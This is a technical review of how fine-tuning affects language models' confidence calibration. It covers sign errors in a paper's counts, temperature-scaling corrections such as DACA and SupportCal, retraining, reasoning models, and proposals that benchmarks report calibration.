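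Entropy, for example, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it ranks outputs in almost the reverse order of average token probability. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR changed by +0.626 for token probability and by −0.638 for entropy. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the count includes them as one improvement and one decline.

According to the paper's appendix, some scores run in the opposite direction, which produces the mirrored values. But the count uses the original signs. Seven of the 12 scores behave like measures of uncertainty: two kinds of entropy, two measures of disagreement between outputs, and the three combined scores. Reversing their signs changes the totals to about 150 improvements and 66 declines.

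The same problem probably also affects the paper's conclusion that agreement-based scores tend to become underconfident after SFT. The score behind that conclusion is higher when sampled outputs disagree. If the analysis treats a high score as high confidence, outputs that became both better and more consistent would count as underconfident.

Average token probability avoids the problem because a higher value always means more confidence. SFT changed its PRR as follows, averaged over the three seeds:

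| Model | Translation | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5 | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

The ordering improved on question answering for all six models and on translation for five. Llama's gains are uncertain because they are about as large as the standard deviation between seeds. On mathematics, the ordering appears to have worsened for four models and improved for two.

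The declines on mathematics may not be real. The paper reports PRR before SFT for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen. For both, its magnitude on mathematics is exactly 0.500 for every score, with no variation between seeds, which looks like a placeholder. If a model gets every problem wrong, all orderings are equally good and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so a program has to return some default.

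The results for the smallest models fit this explanation. On mathematics, all 12 scores for BART and Flan-T5 changed by 0.467 to 0.484, ignoring sign. Twelve scores are unlikely to get worse by almost the same amount. If they all started from a placeholder of 0.5, they ended just above zero, which is about what one would expect from a small model that can hardly do the task. The comparison with the untuned models is therefore of little use for mathematics.

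The results are much more consistent for the other two tasks. With the signs corrected and the three combined scores left out, the ordering improved in 98 of 108 comparisons. Nine of the ten exceptions are for Gemma 2 9B on translation, where all nine scores got worse. Most of the scores measure nearly the same thing, so it's safer to count 12 combinations of model and task, 11 of which improved.

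An improvement in PRR doesn't quite show that the ordering persisted, because SFT also changes the outputs. Before SFT, some of these models don't reliably attempt the task, and a model that rambles instead of translating may get a low PRR for reasons that have little to do with how well its confidence tracks the quality of its outputs. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the task.

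The tuning data may matter too. Xie and colleagues tuned a model on the tested tasks, and its confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly after SFT on a teacher's reasoning.

### More passes and more examples

Comparing the model after one pass over the tuning data with the final model avoids most of the problem with untuned outputs, because both models have learned to attempt the task. Between those two points, the ordering by token probability improved in 15 of 18 cases, including all six on mathematics, though several of the gains were close to zero. The only large decline was for Llama on question answering, where PRR fell by 0.115. Confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of its answers there, and the reverse happened for only 12%.

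PRR also fluctuated during training. For token probability, the largest drop between consecutive passes ranged from 0.020 to 0.200 across models and tasks, with an average of 0.11. Each drop is the worst of nine changes over ten passes, so even a score that fluctuated around a constant level would show one. The learning rate stayed constant. Many developers lower it towards the end of training, which would probably make the last few passes more stable.

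One apparent collapse under repeated training is doubtful. On SQuAD, the figure for a BART score that adds up the probabilities of the model's most likely outputs fell from 0.094 to −0.238, but these numbers appear to be rank correlations left over from the paper's first version. Measured by PRR, the same score improved by 0.436 over all of SFT and lost only 0.049 after the first pass.

The best confidence score can change during training. For Qwen on translation, the ratio between the probabilities of its top output and a lower-ranked one gave the best ordering in the first few passes through the training data, but the sum of the top outputs' probabilities did better later. A developer who picks a score early in training should check it again on the final model.

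The effect of the number of tuning examples is less clear. The researchers tuned models on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, with the same number of passes over the data, and found significant differences in PRR in 31 of the 216 comparisons. More examples also mean more training steps, so they repeated the experiment with 2,500 steps for every model, which left 13 significant differences. Three seeds are too few to detect small effects, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons isn't evidence that the amount of data has no effect.

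### Confidence in familiar-looking inputs

SFT raises the probability of outputs like those in the tuning set, whether or not they are correct. To test whether this affects confidence, *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures how similar each test example is to its nearest neighbour in the tuning data and checks whether the model is more confident on more similar examples.

BART's confidence was related to familiarity on two of the three tasks. The relationship was between 0.12 and 0.32 after every pass on mathematics and between 0.10 and 0.21 on question answering, where 0 means no relationship. It was weaker for Flan-T5 on question answering, and absent for both models on translation, except for one significant result in the opposite direction. Familiarity therefore seems to explain a small part of confidence in some models. The paper reports no such results for the four larger models.

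The researchers also looked at pairs of outputs where the better one had the higher confidence after one pass but the lower confidence after the next. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD, between 80% and 98% of these reversals occurred when confidence changed misleadingly in an output whose quality had stayed the same. Something other than quality must have changed the confidence, and familiarity is one possible cause. For Llama, the share was only 1% to 16%, so this explanation may not apply to larger models.

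The researchers also tuned the six models on part of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular but false answers, and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones on the remaining questions. They counted declines in 35 of 72 cases, but that count has the same problem with signs. The AUROC for token probability alone rose for four models and fell for two. After tuning, it ranged from 0.465 to 0.639, where 0.5 is chance, so token probability was of little use for any of the models.

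One question was whether lightning ever strikes the same place twice. Before tuning, the model correctly answered that it can, with a confidence score of 0.39. After tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

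## When can calibration measured after pretraining stand in for that of the deployed model?

A developer could use calibration measured after pretraining in three ways, each with a different requirement. Choosing among pretraining mixtures works only if the candidates keep their ranking by calibration error after fine-tuning. Setting a confidence threshold for the deployed model requires calibration error to stay near its pretraining level, so that 90% confidence still means about 90% accuracy. Using the pretrained model to correct the tuned model's confidence requires neither, as long as the pretrained model is well calibrated on the questions concerned and its confidence is informative about the tuned model's answers.

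### Choosing among pretraining mixtures

Fan and colleagues recommend choosing pretrained models for commonsense and science by their confidence, which would avoid fine-tuning every candidate. But they also warn that, as models grow, developers "cannot assume that well-calibrated pretraining confidence will carry over".

The recommendation is based mainly on the models with 240 million parameters, and the warning mainly on comparing them with the models with 1 billion. At 240 million parameters, pretraining confidence would identify the more confident of two candidates after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) about 84% of the time on commonsense and 81% on science. At 1 billion, it would do so about 63% and 66% of the time. Most deployed models are much larger than either, so it is safer to follow the warning.

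The recommendation also conflicts with another of their findings. They report that on commonsense tasks, confidence hardly follows accuracy across benchmarks before or after SFT, and they call this systematic miscalibration. If so, choosing a model by its confidence on those tasks wouldn't select a well-calibrated one, so by their own measure the advice could hold only for science.

Instead of relying on calibration measured after pretraining, a developer can fine-tune every candidate model and measure its calibration then. At a thousand tokens per example, one pass over the 326,154 tuning examples would take about 0.3 billion tokens, compared with at least 52 billion to pretrain each of the large models. Skipping this step therefore saves less than 1% of the tokens already used to pretrain the candidate.

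### A threshold of 0.9

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and sends its answers to customers without review whenever the model's confidence is at least 0.9. 1,000 answers meet this threshold, all with confidence close to 0.9. The pretrained model was well calibrated, so the company expects about 100 errors. If the fine-tuned model is right only 70% of the time at that confidence, customers receive 300 wrong answers.

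The actual number of errors could be higher, because fine-tuning usually raises the model's confidence, so more answers pass. If 2,000 pass and 70% are right, customers receive 600 wrong answers.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be poorly calibrated at high confidence. Suppose the other 3,000 answers in the original example are perfectly calibrated. The 1,000 that passed are a quarter of the total and have a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is only 0.05, about the same as many pretrained models score on exam questions. The ECE is low because it averages over all confidence levels, but the company relies on the answers above 0.9.

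Raising the threshold may not help either. If answers with 99% confidence are also right only 70% of the time, no threshold below 99% will bring the error rate down to 10%.

### Temperature scaling, with and without labels

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number τ, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which answer is most probable, but a temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in it. If a model gives two options probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 81% and 19%, and a temperature of 3 to 73% and 27%.

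To choose the temperature, a developer normally takes questions with known answers and finds the value that minimises the average −log *p* penalty on the right option. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, do without the known answers. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), gives each question to both the pretrained and the tuned model and keeps only the questions on which they choose the same option. It then finds the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's, by minimising the average of

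$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\tau) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_{\tau,i}}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the pretrained model's probability for option *i* and *q<sub>τ,i</sub>* is the tuned model's at temperature τ. The pretrained model's probabilities take the place of the label. If it gives the shared answer 70%, the fit pulls the tuned model towards 70%.

On MMLU, DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject and averaged the results:

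| Tuned model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Labels may still be useful. MMLU's validation split has only about 27 questions per subject, so the temperatures fitted with them were noisy. The corrected models may also be better calibrated than they look. The researchers seem to have calculated ECE separately for each subject, and with around 250 test questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an average ECE of 0.05 or more. The small differences between the last two columns mean little.

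DACA's reference model doesn't have to be the pretrained version of the tuned model. OpenAI hasn't released a pretrained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's confidence using each of three much smaller pretrained models. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and was lowest with the best-calibrated reference. DACA's success is therefore evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated on such questions, but it doesn't show that a tuned model keeps any of the calibration it had before tuning.

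Luo and colleagues also report that, after correction, the answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate. This is useful to someone with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When every confidence is lowered, fewer answers exceed the threshold, and those that still do had the highest confidence to begin with. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers by confidence when there are two options, and when there are more it can, but usually only slightly.

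When choosing between mixtures, a developer who plans to recalibrate the tuned model anyway should give more weight to each candidate's accuracy and ordering than to its calibration error, because temperature scaling can do little to improve the first two.

### Questions on which the models disagree

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. The tuned model gives A a probability of 95%, while the pretrained model gives B 70%. Matching the pretrained model would mean lowering A to 30%, but raising the temperature can only bring A down towards 50%, which it would reach at infinite temperature. If enough questions are like this, the temperature fitted to all the questions together will be far too high, making the tuned model underconfident on the rest.

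Even if the tuned model's confidence matched the pretrained model's exactly, it would be miscalibrated, because the pretrained model's confidence estimates whether its own answer is right, and tuning has often changed that answer for the better. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the pretrained model is right 35% of the time and the tuned model 55%. If the tuned model used the pretrained model's well-calibrated confidence, it would be underconfident by 20 points on those questions and by 6 points overall.

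Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature for a single question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for more. For example, if three options have tuned logits of 3, 2.9 and −10 and pretrained probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the best temperature is finite. An infinite temperature would split the probability evenly, giving far too much to the third option, which has a low probability under both models.

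*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out the exact condition for the best temperature to be finite. For each question, it takes the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the pretrained model's probabilities, and subtracts their plain average. The mean of this difference over the questions used to fit the temperature must be positive.

They also show that leaving out every disagreement wastes information. The models in their study disagreed on a median of 29% of questions on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. As they added these questions back into the fit, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

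*SupportCal* therefore gives each disagreement a weight. It starts with the pretrained model's probability for the tuned model's choice, divided by the pretrained model's probability for its own choice. If the pretrained model gives 45% to its own choice, B, and 40% to the tuned model's choice, A, the ratio is 0.89. If it gives them 80% and 10%, the ratio is 0.125. The method then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models, so a near-tie counts for less if those models give A a low probability. Questions on which the tuned model and the original pretrained model agree keep a weight of 1.

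| Test set | Tuned models | Uncorrected | Option shuffling | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA | 7 | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

These are mean ECEs. Option shuffling averages a model's probabilities over different orders of the options and needs no pretrained model. On MathQA it did as well as DACA on average, and for Llama 3 8B its ECE was 0.018, against more than 0.06 for both methods. A developer should try it before running a second model.

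*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection to DACA, that it matches only the final confidence and ignores how tuning changed the calculations behind it. A single temperature can't repair those calculations, or correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

### Using labels for more training

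With a few thousand labelled questions, a developer can also train the model again. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) took four models that had been through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning from human feedback and trained them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data:

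| Model | Test data | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Same datasets | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | Same datasets | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Same datasets | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | Same datasets | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Tülu 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
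| OLMo 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Training beat temperature scaling for all four models on familiar datasets, but it was clearly better for only two on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose by 1 to 9 percentage points in every case, which may account for part of the improvement.

Despite its name, the method is ordinary SFT on questions and answers. Xiao and colleagues found that adding their penalty for calibration error made little difference here. Xie and colleagues also found that SFT on the tested tasks repaired calibration. Both results fit the theory that a proper loss favours calibration on data like the training set.

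The extra penalty mattered in a second version, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Tülu's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with the penalty. Xiao and colleagues explain this with an accuracy threshold above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. But they define the threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach, so the explanation is true by definition and doesn't help a developer find the threshold.

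Temperature scaling is easier to maintain than retraining. It adds one parameter, can't change any answer, and is simple to refit when the model changes. Retraining produces a new model, so the developer has to check everything else about it again. Xiao and colleagues checked how often judges preferred the retrained models' replies and found little change in most comparisons.

### What changes before deployment

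Later training can change a model's calibration after it has been measured. Luo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive training stages on MedMCQA. ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after direct preference optimisation, and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so a measurement taken after SFT would have underestimated the final error by about two fifths. DACA, which uses the pretrained model as a reference, reduced ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 at every stage. The pretrained model was therefore still useful for correcting the tuned model's calibration, even though it no longer gave a fair estimate of it.

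The chat format can raise confidence further. Measuring the pretrained model on plain text leaves that out entirely.

Reasoning before answering seems to defeat the reference as well. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, took answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models on five datasets and measured the pretrained versions' confidence in them. They used a root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives large gaps more weight:

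| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, answer alone | 0.41–0.66 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Pretrained model, reasoning and answer | 0.22–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 replies by the tuned model | 0.08–0.14 | 0.81–0.85 |

Each range covers the five models. The pretrained models' confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, and it was misleading when the reasoning was included.

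The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, suggest why. The tuned models got 91% of the problems right on average, yet the pretrained models' confidence in the answers alone had an error of 0.81. Overconfidence can't produce an error that large when so few answers are wrong, so the pretrained models must have given very low probabilities to answers that were mostly right. They had to judge the result of a calculation without seeing the working. With the working included, the error was still 0.40, perhaps because the tuned models' long chains of reasoning differ from what a pretrained model would write.

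The questions may also differ from those in the original measurement. When Tan and colleagues used pretrained models to score tuned models' written answers, the method worked very well on TriviaQA but much less well on three other sets of factual questions. These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | Tuned model's confidence | Pretrained model's confidence | Labelled temperature scaling |
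|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

The other two models showed the same pattern on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the pretrained model's confidence had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 after labelled scaling. On MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence had the lower error for both models. For Qwen2.5 7B, its ECE was 0.039, compared with 0.226 after labelled scaling. Neither correction is safe to use without checking it on the relevant questions.

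Running a second model on every answer also takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues trained a small linear map to estimate the pretrained model's last internal state from the tuned model's. The map added almost no compute, and ECE on TriviaQA was only slightly higher, at 0.039. But because the map approximates the pretrained model, it can't be expected to correct that model's failures, and its ECE on SQuAD was 0.313.

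### What developers publish

Buyers usually can't look up the deployed model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others. They present their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. It also predates the autumn 2026 releases.

Some system cards include related measurements. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 gives results for factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. These results show how willing the model is to guess, but not whether its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

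Outside evaluators sometimes measure the calibration of released models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) compares the two models' stated confidence with their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Both had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. Users can see this kind of confidence, although few ask questions that hard.

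Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include calibration scores. They propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat missing scores as a flaw, like missing basic training settings. Most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so measuring calibration only requires adding a confidence for each answer.

Their argument covers research as well as deployment. Researchers often use one model to grade another, write training data or pick which examples to label. If that model is confidently wrong, its errors can distort the grades, end up in the next model's training data or lead researchers to skip the examples that most need a label.

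Current scoring also gives developers a reason to train models to guess. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. If they deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense support this kind of change as well as the extra column.

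The column would need the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE, because a model could rank well on ECE alone by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Reports would also have to specify the kind of confidence measured, because option probabilities and stated confidence can give opposite results. The proposal can't yet cover long open-ended answers, because there is no agreed definition of confidence or correctness for them.

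### Checking the tuned model directly

The simplest and most useful way to check a threshold is to run the final model on questions like those users will ask, with the same chat format and reasoning, and grade a random sample of the answers that pass. Out of 100 answers, a model that is right 90% of the time will usually make 4 to 16 errors, and one that is right 70% of the time will usually make 21 to 39. Grading 100 answers is therefore enough to catch the failure in the earlier example. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points would take nearly 900 graded answers.

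The developer should also record what share of all answers pass, since a model can meet the target even if almost none do. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC on the full sample help the developer decide what to do about a bad result. If AUROC is high and ECE is poor, a new temperature or threshold will probably be enough. If AUROC is close to 0.5, no rescaling will help, and the system needs another source of confidence. Any later training can change these results, so the developer has to repeat the check for each new version.

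Zollo and colleagues offer a check that needs no labels and uses only the tuned model. They sample two answers to each question and record whether they agree. Because one pair is weak evidence about its question, they pool the pairs over many questions to estimate how often answers with a given confidence agree with a second answer. If answers with a token probability of 0.95 agree with the second answer 70% of the time, the method lowers their confidence to 0.70. After fitting this correction, they need only one answer to each new question.

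The corrected confidence provably approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, whatever the data. The guarantee is weak for small samples, because halving the error bound takes more than 64 times as many questions. Across nine reasoning models and five datasets, the correction also brought confidence much closer to accuracy.

However, replies can agree and still be wrong. Even with 100 replies per question, agreement among the Qwen3 models had a calibration error of 0.04 on GSM8K but 0.20 on WebQuestions. A model that repeats the same mistake will pass this check with high confidence, and only labelled answers can expose the error.
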